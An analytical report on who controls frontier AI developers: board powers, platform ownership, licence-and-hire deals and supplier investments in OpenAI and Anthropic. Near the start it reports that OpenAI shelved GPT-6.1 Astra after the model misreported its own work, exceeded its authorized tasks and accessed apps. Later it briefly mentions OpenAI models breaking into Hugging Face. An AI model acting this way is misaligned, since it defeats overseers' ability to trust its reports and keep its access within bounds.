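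On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorized tasks and accurately reported what it had done.

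OpenAI does not appear to have said who decided to shelve the model. Jain is the only official named in press accounts, and she explained the decision without saying whether she made it. Under OpenAI's framework, Altman or his alternate would normally make such a decision. Management therefore probably shelved the model, but the committee could have requested this or made clear that it would not allow a release. Nothing public suggests that the board overruled an executive who wanted to go ahead.

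The decision shows that OpenAI can abandon a launch a few weeks before the planned date, but not whether the committee could force that result on an unwilling chief executive. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it, so there may have been other disputes over releases, won or lost, that outsiders never heard about.

The commercial cost of cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was probably modest, because customers already had a strong recent model to use. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

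### The amoral drift argument

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the tendency of listed companies to abandon social commitments "amoral drift." Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company at a high price and plans to raise profits by polluting more. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision to sell will hardly affect the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution do not feel responsible for it and sell. Directors who want to keep control expect this and adopt the more profitable policy themselves. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximize shareholder value.

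Proposed remedies for drift away from a company's social goals include extra votes for founders and boards that shareholders cannot remove. Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted versions of these. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the two companies will probably drift anyway, because they guarded against ordinary shareholders while giving large stakes to employees and technology companies, who have far more leverage. It also considers raising money through bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals. These would make the company less dependent on paying people in shares, but few investors would buy them on the scale that AI requires.

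Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reports Tallarita's argument that a company serious about its social purpose has to constrain both investors and executives. But if a company ruled out the pursuit of profit completely, he says, investors would prefer rivals that left the matter vague. He recommends directors with more varied views and more time for the job, but thinks only government can control the gravest risks, using laws like those for nuclear materials.

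OpenAI's history up to 2024 fits the argument well. Most of the directors who dismissed Altman left, and Campbell testified that their replacements lacked the same kind of safety experience. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control, and its AGI Readiness team, which included Campbell.

Later events fit this pattern less well. OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control failed in 2025 after two attorneys general intervened, so drift is not inevitable when someone outside the company can block it. In the summer of 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company restarted a large run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports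 that Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman, called the pause a positive sign. It also lists four people who recently left OpenAI after leading its work on safety or ethics.

A company that cared only about profit might also have paused after a damaging break-in. It might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra too, since customers do not want a model that misreports its own work. A better test is a model that customers want but whose risks fall mainly on other people.

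GPT-6 Astra comes closer to that test. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model and expanded its safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company concluded Astra did reach the critical level, then released it on 3 September with stronger protections. OpenAI therefore accepted some delay and extra cost, but it released the model less than four weeks after the warning. Whether this counts as drift depends on how well the protections work, which the timing alone cannot show.

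At Anthropic, the founders' votes and the Trust's power over directors block the hostile takeover that Hart and Zingales feared. Pressure from employees and suppliers remains. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the company is losing allies in the AI safety movement that helped create it. This is evidence that people who know the company well distrust it, but it doesn't prove that the company's decisions have changed. At the listing, Amodei said that an "obsession with safety" had been part of Anthropic from the start (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). The company has been public for less than three weeks, which is too short a time to judge.

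In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) worry instead that people appointed to guard a mission may have too much power and harm both the investors and the mission. The events of 2023 also offer some support for this view. OpenAI's directors acted to strengthen their oversight of Altman, but they nearly lost the company and left him with a board that had less AI safety experience than the previous one.

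## Developers owned by a platform company

Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab each belong to a platform company. They have no independent board that can overrule their managers; only the parent company's directors can do that. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a board with that power, at least on paper.

A lab inside a larger company is either a division, which has no separate legal existence, or a subsidiary, which is a separate company whose shares the parent holds. The difference matters little for control, because the parent elects a subsidiary's directors, and Delaware courts expect the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary to manage it in the parent's interest. Either way, the parent sets the lab's budget, decides how many chips it gets, chooses which products use its models, and can reorganize it or replace its head without an outside vote. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, the founders'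 extra votes also stop other shareholders from replacing the parent's board.

### DeepMind's attempts to gain independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million, after Facebook had dropped out of talks. As part of the sale, the founders got Google to promise that it would set up an ethics board and that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. Google never published the ethics board's membership, so outsiders could not tell whether the board did anything.

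Google's money let DeepMind operate while selling almost nothing to outsiders. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google waived £1.1 billion of its debts. Few other investors would have funded so many years of research, which included AlphaFold, the protein-structure system for which Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize.

Google also used its power to reorganize the lab. In November 2018 it announced it would take over DeepMind's health team, which made software for British hospitals. The move ended the panel of outside reviewers that DeepMind had appointed to oversee the team.

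DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. They proposed a partial spinout and, separately, a legal structure like those of nonprofit groups, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build, according to The Verge's account of a *Wall Street Journal* report. Google replied that more independence made no sense after it had invested so much, and it ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

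DeepMind's founders had most of their bargaining power before the sale, when Facebook was another possible buyer. Afterwards, Google owned the company and did not have to agree to any further terms. Unlike the later charters of Anthropic and OpenAI, the 2014 promises also did not give a separate body the power to choose directors.

### The 2023 merger and the 2026 change of leadership

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI research team. Demis Hassabis led the new unit, Google DeepMind, and Brain co-founder Jeff Dean became its chief scientist. Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet, said the merger would speed up progress, according to The Verge's *Google’s big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*.

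The merger gave Hassabis more researchers and a larger role in Google's business, but it also made the lab much less separate from that business. Google DeepMind builds Gemini, the family of models that Google uses in its search engine, cloud services and a chatbot app. The app had reached 1 billion users by October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

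On 5 August 2026 Hassabis handed over the running of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously its chief technology officer. Kavukcuoglu is now a senior vice president who reports to Pichai, and he also oversees the Gemini app. Hassabis became the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and advises on models and research. He told staff that the decision was his own, in a message published in Pichai and Hassabis' *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Alphabet's shareholders had no vote on the change. *A sudden shakeup at Google DeepMind* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the company's shares fell by about 5% on the news.

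*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers said the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California and reduced the lab's independence. Google disputes this and says the lab keeps separate leadership and autonomy in research. The engineers have a point, since the lab no longer has a chief executive. But Pichai could already overrule Hassabis, so the lab lost no legal right when it lost a famous advocate at its head.

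In the months before the reshuffle, Gemini 3.5 Pro missed several release dates, and Google's models trailed those of its rivals, especially at coding. Google has since released Gemini 4, one of the strongest public models. Google said it was already training Gemini 4 before Hassabis stepped back, so the new structure had little to do with the recovery, at least at first.

A deal with the Pentagon is better evidence of what DeepMind gave up in 2014. In February 2025 Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons from its published principles. In April 2026 it agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider. Some London staff began a union campaign in May. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through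 a conciliation service. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees have publicly said they resigned over the deal.

An independent DeepMind might have signed a similar contract, as OpenAI did, even though no platform company owns it. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Its leaders could make that decision for the company, whereas a head of DeepMind who objected could only argue with Google or resign.

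### Competing with cloud customers for chips

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and uses them for research, its own products and cloud customers. When chips are scarce, an experiment at DeepMind can take capacity that Google could have sold.

On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai said the company plans computing capacity first for DeepMind's training of frontier models, because everything else depends on them, and then for Search, YouTube and the cloud business. He added that cloud revenue would have been higher if Google could have met demand, which suggests that he holds back capacity from paying customers.

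Some DeepMind researchers lack computing power even though DeepMind has priority over customers. Andrew Dai told Bloomberg that he left because he could not get enough computing power to improve how AI understands images (The Star, *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*, 2026). He said that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned their work. Google Brain researchers used to receive credits to spend on chips in an internal market. Dai said that researchers who want more capacity now often choose short-term questions whose answers could go into the next Gemini.

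Dai and most of the other critics in that article left to found companies, so they may be unusually frustrated with Google. But their complaint fits Pichai's account, because putting frontier models first leaves fewer resources for everything else. A long-term safety project would have the same difficulty if it didn't contribute to the next model.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, thinks Google Cloud has won its contest with Gemini for computing power. Cloud revenue doubled in a year, to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. DeepMind could have received a smaller share of Alphabet's computing power and still had more than the year before, because the total supply was growing too. At the start of 2026, Alphabet planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on capital projects, more than twice its 2025 spending, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

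### How X, xAI and SpaceX became one company

Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models, in 2023. In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Asplund's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI* identifies the seller as Musk's private holding company. The share exchange valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion net of debt. The deal gave xAI a stream of posts to train on and a ready audience for Grok.

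SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's former shareholders received about a fifth of the combined company.

Musk was chief executive of both SpaceX and xAI (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). Neither company was publicly traded, so there was no market price to check the terms against. If xAI was really worth $240 billion, its shareholders would have exchanged it for a fifth of a company worth $1,240 billion, or $248 billion, gaining $8 billion at the expense of SpaceX's shareholders. Musk owned shares in both companies, so he would have profited from this error only if he held a larger fraction of xAI than of SpaceX. An investor who owned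 shares only in SpaceX would have borne a full share of the loss.

Musk ran all three businesses before and after the mergers, so the mergers did little to change who made the decisions, but they reduced investors' power to refuse him. While xAI was separate, it had to raise money from investors, who could demand conditions or decline to invest. It raised $20 billion from them in January 2026. SpaceX can now pay for xAI's work out of its own funds, and former xAI investors hold shares in a company where Musk has most of the votes.

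Common ownership also removed a possible check on how Grok reaches the public. Around the start of 2026, people on X used Grok to make sexualized images of real people without their consent. X restricted the feature after regulators in several countries objected. If X and Grok had had different owners, X might have switched Grok off sooner, though it might also have kept it running for the traffic.

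### Meta's new lab and its stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta with a small group of colleagues. Later that month Zuckerberg put all of Meta's AI teams into a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and made Wang the company's first chief AI officer, as Fortune (2025) reported. Wang was to report directly to Zuckerberg, according to Economy Middle East's *Meta invests $14.3 billion for 49 percent stake in Scale AI*.

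Meta reorganized the lab again in August and cut about 600 of its jobs in October. Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's original AI research lab in 2013, left to start his own company. Zuckerberg could thus replace the leadership and change the direction of a major AI developer within months. According to analysts Fortune cited in August, investors seemed to care mainly about whether the new lab would improve Meta's products and increase its advertising sales.

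Meta's shares in Scale have no votes, but The American Bazaar (2025) reports that Wang, one of Meta's most senior executives, kept his seat on Scale's board. He owes a duty to Scale in that role and cannot outvote the other directors alone. Meta also obtained priority access to Scale's data operations, according to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

Although Meta's stake carried no votes, two of Scale's other customers, Google and Microsoft, began moving work away because they worried about sharing confidential data with a company so close to Meta, according to Particle.news' *Meta Finalizes $14.8 Billion Scale AI Investment, Wang to Head Superintelligence Effort*. As they left, Scale became more dependent on Meta.

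### Alibaba, ByteDance and the Chinese state's special shares

Two of China's leading AI developers are also part of platform companies. Alibaba, which runs shopping sites and a large cloud business, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin and founded TikTok, makes Doubao. Both can pay for AI with money from their established businesses. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, then about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

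Insiders have great influence over both parent companies, Alibaba and ByteDance. A group of senior managers called the Alibaba Partnership nominates a majority of Alibaba's directors. Shareholders vote on the nominees, but if they reject one, the Partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. ByteDance is unlisted, and its founder, Zhang Yiming, owns about a fifth of it and reportedly has a majority of the votes.

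State bodies also hold small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares, in some of these companies' subsidiaries. In April 2021 an investment company owned by three state entities, one of them a fund backed by China's internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2023 that this director had a say in strategy and investment and could choose the editor-in-chief, who oversees content. It also reported that a state fund had just bought 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao, an Alibaba media subsidiary.

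These stakes are in subsidiaries that run media businesses, not in the parent companies, and there is no public evidence that their special rights cover Qwen or Doubao. ByteDance has said that the stake has no effect on its operations outside China. A shareholder with 1% of the shares and one of three board seats cannot force a decision by formal vote.

However, the Chinese government can hold back a model without owning shares. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if their services could influence public opinion. The special shares therefore probably give officials better information and earlier influence rather than a new power over releases.

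### Hiring a start-up's leaders without buying the company

A platform company can also gain control of a start-up's work without owning the start-up, by licensing its technology and hiring its founders and leading researchers. The start-up uses the licence fee to pay its investors and carries on under new management.

| Start-up | Licensee and date | Reported payment | Who moved | What happened to the start-up |
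| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflection, a chatbot developer | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of the staff | It turned to selling AI to businesses |
| Character.AI, a chatbot developer | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and some researchers | It kept running its app |
| Windsurf, a maker of coding tools | Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen and some researchers | Another start-up, Cognition, bought it |
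| Groq, a chip designer | Nvidia, December 2025 | $20 billion | Jonathan Ross and other leaders | It kept its cloud service |
| Hume AI, a developer of voice models | Google, January 2026 | Undisclosed | Alan Cowen and several engineers | It kept selling its models |

A platform company can gain practical control of an AI start-up by licensing its models and hiring the few people who know how to improve them, because the start-up's value lies largely in those models and people. The start-up still owns its technology and can license it to others, but it may be unable to build a competitive successor.

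The structure also avoids some of the usual obstacles to a takeover. A board can usually grant a non-exclusive licence without the shareholder vote that a merger normally requires. Investors have little reason to object if the payment gives them a good return. DIGITIMES reports that analysts saw the non-voting stake in Scale as a way to avoid the scrutiny that acquisitions attract. However, competition authorities have examined some licence-and-hire deals as mergers.

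Safeguards in a start-up's charter do not apply to employees after they move to another company. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, but its founders took on no equivalent duty to the public when they joined Microsoft. If OpenAI's staff had accepted Microsoft's offer to hire them in November 2023, the effect would have been similar but on a much larger scale. Microsoft already had a licence to most of OpenAI's technology, so it mainly needed the people.

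Control gained by hiring key people may not last. Noam Shazeer returned to Google in the Character.AI deal and became a co-leader of Gemini, but he left for OpenAI in June 2026. Google kept what he had built for it but lost his future work.

### Steady funding and independent judgement

A platform company can give a lab money without asking it to make a profit soon, and can put its models into products that people already use. This could make it easier for the lab to be cautious. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model is nearly a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do well overall without it. Search, YouTube and Google's other consumer services brought in about three-quarters of Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so Alphabet could withhold a dangerous model for months and remain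 very profitable.

Whether it would do so is less certain. After Gemini fell behind in 2026, one DeepMind engineer told Nolan that they were working 60-hour weeks and felt a need to catch up. Three of the lab's engineers blamed the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro on Google's neglect of coding, so the delays do not show that Google puts safety first. Distribution also makes a mistake more harmful, because a company with a billion users can expose many of them to a faulty model before anyone outside notices the problem.

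Google DeepMind has no equivalent of the OpenAI nonprofit's safety committee, because Alphabet's management can overrule the lab's internal councils or change their membership. Researchers can threaten to leave for rival labs, which are eager to hire them, but departures and an open letter did not make Google cancel its Pentagon contract.

If DeepMind had become independent in 2021, it would still have depended on powerful backers for billions of dollars and huge numbers of chips, and Google was the obvious supplier of both. Discovery Loop, which Dean left Google in August 2026 to found, is in a similar position. It is an independent public benefit corporation that will use AI to speed up scientific research, but Alphabet is a founding investor and its cloud provider.

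## Cloud and chip suppliers that are also investors

Anthropic and OpenAI buy much of their computing power from companies that own part of them, though neither developer belongs to a platform company. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia have each put more than $10 billion into one or both developers without gaining the right to choose a director. These investors' influence comes from supply contracts and financing terms instead.

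### How a supplier gains influence without votes

Typically the supplier invests in a developer, the developer spends the money on the supplier's cloud or chips, and the contracts between them add other rights:

- exclusivity, which obliges the developer to buy computing power or sell its models only through the supplier;
- first refusal, which lets the supplier match a rival's offer before the developer accepts it;
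- a revenue share, which gives one company a percentage of the other's sales;
- access to models, which lets the supplier use them in its own products;
- information rights, which let the supplier see accounts, plans or technical details;
- conditional financing, which the supplier can hold back if the developer misses a target.

Exclusivity gives a supplier the most leverage, because a developer that cannot buy elsewhere must accept whatever capacity the supplier provides. Conditional financing only influences a developer that needs the money.

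### One dollar's trip around the circle

In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which would run on Nvidia's chips. One of Nvidia's dollars might travel like this:

1. Nvidia pays Anthropic a dollar for new shares.
2. Anthropic pays the dollar to Microsoft for time on Azure.
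3. Microsoft spends part of it, say 60 cents, on Nvidia chips.
4. Nvidia makes the chips for 15 cents and keeps 45 cents of gross profit, along with its shares in Anthropic.

Suppose a fraction s of a supplier's investment returns as sales, and the supplier keeps a fraction m of those sales as profit. Each dollar invested then costs the supplier 1 − sm dollars, or 55 cents with the illustrative numbers above (1 − 0.6 × 0.75). An ordinary investor pays the full dollar for the same shares, so the supplier can afford to bid more. This advantage disappears if the supplier could have sold the same chips to someone else, which is often true when chips are scarce.

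Critics of this circular financing worry that it makes demand for AI look stronger than it is. Whether they are right depends on how much of the computing bill outside customers pay. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), so investors had to cover at least half the bill. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) calculates from an amended filing that by the third quarter of 2026, the bill was $9.9 billion against revenue of $17 billion, or about 58 cents per dollar of revenue.

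Some of that revenue also comes from suppliers, which use Claude or resell it. Before Anthropic published its accounts, Rolfes (2026) guessed in *Anthropic* that Amazon and Google might provide 15% to 30% of revenue. Without 30% of its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic would still have had about $11.9 billion, enough to pay for its computing. Circular financing was therefore essential to Anthropic in 2025 but is much less so now.

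Broadcom's financing of Anthropic is circular. Anthropic leases chip equipment from Broadcom for about $125.2 billion over five years. Broadcom has agreed to lend up to $42 billion towards this rent, but Anthropic cannot take the loan as cash, according to Rijo. Interest is 9% a year, or 13% during a breach of the agreement, and Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter. At the lower rate, a dollar of rent postponed for five years would grow to about $1.56.

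### Microsoft's rewritten agreement with OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. At the conversion in October 2025, its stake of about 27% was worth roughly $135 billion, according to OpenAI (2025). OpenAI has since raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the round would have diluted Microsoft's stake to about 23%, although Particle News still reported 26.79% afterward.

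Microsoft's influence depends mostly on its commercial agreement with OpenAI. The two companies signed a new one at the time of the conversion and announced an amendment in April 2026.

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's computing supply | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | No first refusal; OpenAI will buy another $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |
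| Where OpenAI sells access to its models for use in other software | Azure only | Azure only, until AGI | Any cloud, but products ship first on Azure |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive; does not cover AGI | Lasts to 2032, covers models after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Lasts to 2032; not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until 2030 | Until an expert panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, with a cap on the total |

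Before October 2025, OpenAI's board could cut Microsoft off from the company's most advanced technology by declaring that the company had built AGI. The October agreement weakened this power by requiring an independent panel to verify the declaration and letting Microsoft keep its rights to later models, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Verified AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its revenue share. The April amendment removed both consequences by ending exclusivity immediately and making the payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress.

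An AGI declaration may still affect Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Under the October agreement, that access ends in 2030 or when the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. Microsoft (2026) does not mention research methods in its announcement of the April amendment, so this rule probably still applies.

These research rights also cover models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. If OpenAI kept a dangerous model from the public, Microsoft might still be entitled to it. The companies have not published the full agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI could refuse on safety grounds. The October terms allow OpenAI to publish the weights of models that meet certain capability criteria, which suggests a contract with a minority shareholder limits a decision that would otherwise belong to OpenAI's board.

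Amazon put the October terms under strain within four months. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion and that Amazon's cloud would become the only outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. In a joint statement with OpenAI that day, Microsoft (2026) said that their terms had not changed. Azure would still host every "stateless" request to OpenAI's models, meaning one the system handles without keeping a record of earlier requests, even if it came through Amazon. Agents usually need to keep track of what they have done, so Amazon still had some room to sell services of its own.

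Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but did not sue, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Two months later it amended its agreement with OpenAI and gave up exclusivity. In return, it no longer has to share its own revenue with OpenAI, and it will receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030 even if AGI arrives sooner. Particle News reports that this share is 20%, capped at a total of $38 billion. If only payments after the amendment count toward the cap, OpenAI would reach it after another $190 billion of revenue.

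By June 2026, Microsoft had paid OpenAI $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. In the year to June, it earned $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, probably about 70% of its AI revenue, according to 陆 (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reports another $10 billion in the following quarter, nearly 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. Microsoft would therefore lose a lot of revenue if it cut OpenAI off, but it has prepared for a weaker relationship by investing in Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, and by releasing seven models of its own in June 2026.

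### Amazon's and Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI

Amazon had completed its $50 billion investment in OpenAI by the end of July 2026, which gave it roughly 5% of the company, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. As part of the deal, OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip.

In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, with an instalment for each gigawatt of Nvidia systems that OpenAI put into use. OpenAI would therefore have received more of Nvidia's money only by installing more of its chips. The companies never turned this plan into a binding contract. In February 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round, which would buy about 3.5% of the company at the $852 billion valuation.

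OpenAI also has large suppliers with no comparable stake. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of computing contracts that OpenAI has signed, including some maximum amounts that OpenAI may never spend. Oracle's share is about $300 billion, more than the $250 billion promised to Microsoft. Most of the contracts have no published cancellation terms, so it is unclear how much OpenAI must pay if its plans change.

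### Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic

Anthropic's filings show that Amazon has agreed to limit its non-voting stake to 12% and Google to 14.99%, though each can waive its own limit. They also show that Anthropic must pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft a minimum amount, however little capacity it uses.

| Supplier | Stake after the listing | Anthropic's spending commitment | How Anthropic can leave |
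| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the problem |
| Amazon | 14.6% | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after the same kind of breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | Total undisclosed | At least $47.2 billion, to June 2033 | After the same kind of breach; it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |

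Anthropic expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's TPU chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031.

Amazon's economic interest in Anthropic is larger than its 14.6% stake suggests. Amazon made some of its early investment through loans that convert into a fixed number of shares at about $3.37 each. The $6.2 billion of these loans outstanding before the listing could convert into shares worth about $152.8 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the final prospectus. Amazon's 12% ownership limit, which evidently uses a wider count of shares than the 14.6% figure does, allowed only a small part of the loans to convert at the listing. If all the loans converted, Amazon would own 23.6% of Anthropic.

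Amazon has a strong interest in Anthropic's success. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Amazon valued its position in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic will spend on Amazon's cloud over ten years. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon's net income of $62.6 billion included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mainly from Anthropic. If Amazon damaged Anthropic by withholding computing power, it could lose far more on its investment than it gained in a price dispute.

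Amazon and Google can still influence Anthropic through financing they have promised but not yet paid. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion installments, as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that this offer expires 30 months after an event such as a listing, which would put the expiry in about May 2029. Google had offered $20 billion, subject to conditions in certain computing agreements with other companies and to targets for Anthropic's revenue over the previous year. It can defer the part tied to revenue if Anthropic misses the targets.

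Anthropic redacted the targets and milestones in its public filings, but the terms clearly reward faster growth in chips and sales. If Anthropic delayed a model and its revenue fell below a target, it could lose access to some of Google's money just when that money was needed.

### The $26 billion sale to seven suppliers

When Anthropic listed in November 2026, seven technology companies bought $26 billion of its non-voting shares at the public offer price. Google and Nvidia paid $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, and Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each. An investment arm of TSMC paid $500 million. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Micron makes memory for AI chips, and TSMC manufactures the chips.

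The new shares amount to only about 2.4% of Anthropic. The sale also reduced the suppliers' leverage because, as Zinner explains, Anthropic immediately received $12.5 billion that it would otherwise have had to meet conditions to get. Google's $10 billion counted towards the $20 billion it had offered on conditions, and AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards the investment of up to $5 billion it had promised to make as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips.

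Non-voting shares also make these relationships harder for outsiders to follow. Anthropic's prospectus defines its main owners and related parties by their voting shares, so the sections on those groups leave out Amazon and Google. Cape Fear Advisors compared the November prospectus with filings by Anthropic's suppliers, investors and hosts, and found 18 separate relationships. The two parties named each other in only four of them. Alphabet, for example, described a $20 billion financing commitment to "a private company" without naming Anthropic.

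### Anthropic's dependence on SpaceX

SpaceX has no disclosed stake in Anthropic, but it can put pressure on the company because Anthropic rents computing power in SpaceX's Colossus data centres. The two also compete directly.

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Either company could end the original agreement with 90 days' notice. The deal has since grown to as much as $120.5 billion. Anthropic expects to receive the last of the capacity in December 2026 and then to pay about $3.1 billion a month.

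Neither side can cancel the expanded agreements until their initial periods end in January and March 2027. After that, either can cancel with 90 days' notice. If the notice can begin as soon as those periods end, Anthropic could lose the capacity between about April and June 2027. At the full rate, Anthropic will pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, close to the $9.9 billion it spent on all computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

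In June, Rolfes estimated that leaving SpaceX in an emergency would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, reconfiguration and slower service. The monthly fee is now about two and a half times what it was under the deal Rolfes analysed, so leaving would probably cost much more.

Musk, who holds most of SpaceX's votes, could therefore do serious damage to a rival without breaking a contract. SpaceX can also use its computing power for products such as Grok 5, according to its filing, quoted by Willison (2026). But Cape Fear Advisors calculates that a year of the contract is worth about 63% of SpaceX's revenue. Musk would have to give up most of that income or find another customer very quickly.

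### The Federal Trade Commission's study

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has seen far more of these contracts than the public has. In January 2024 it used its section 6(b) power to demand information for research from Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its staff examined the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships and published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* on 17 January 2025.

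The staff found that the cloud companies received substantial equity and revenue-sharing rights, along with some rights to exclusivity, consultation and control. The contracts required the developers to spend much of the investment on their partners' clouds. In return, the developers got discounted computing power. The cloud companies and developers also exchanged technical and business information that other companies could not obtain.

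The report raised three possible harms to competition. The partnerships could make computing power and skilled engineers harder for other developers to get, make it more expensive for a developer to change clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about developers they also compete with.

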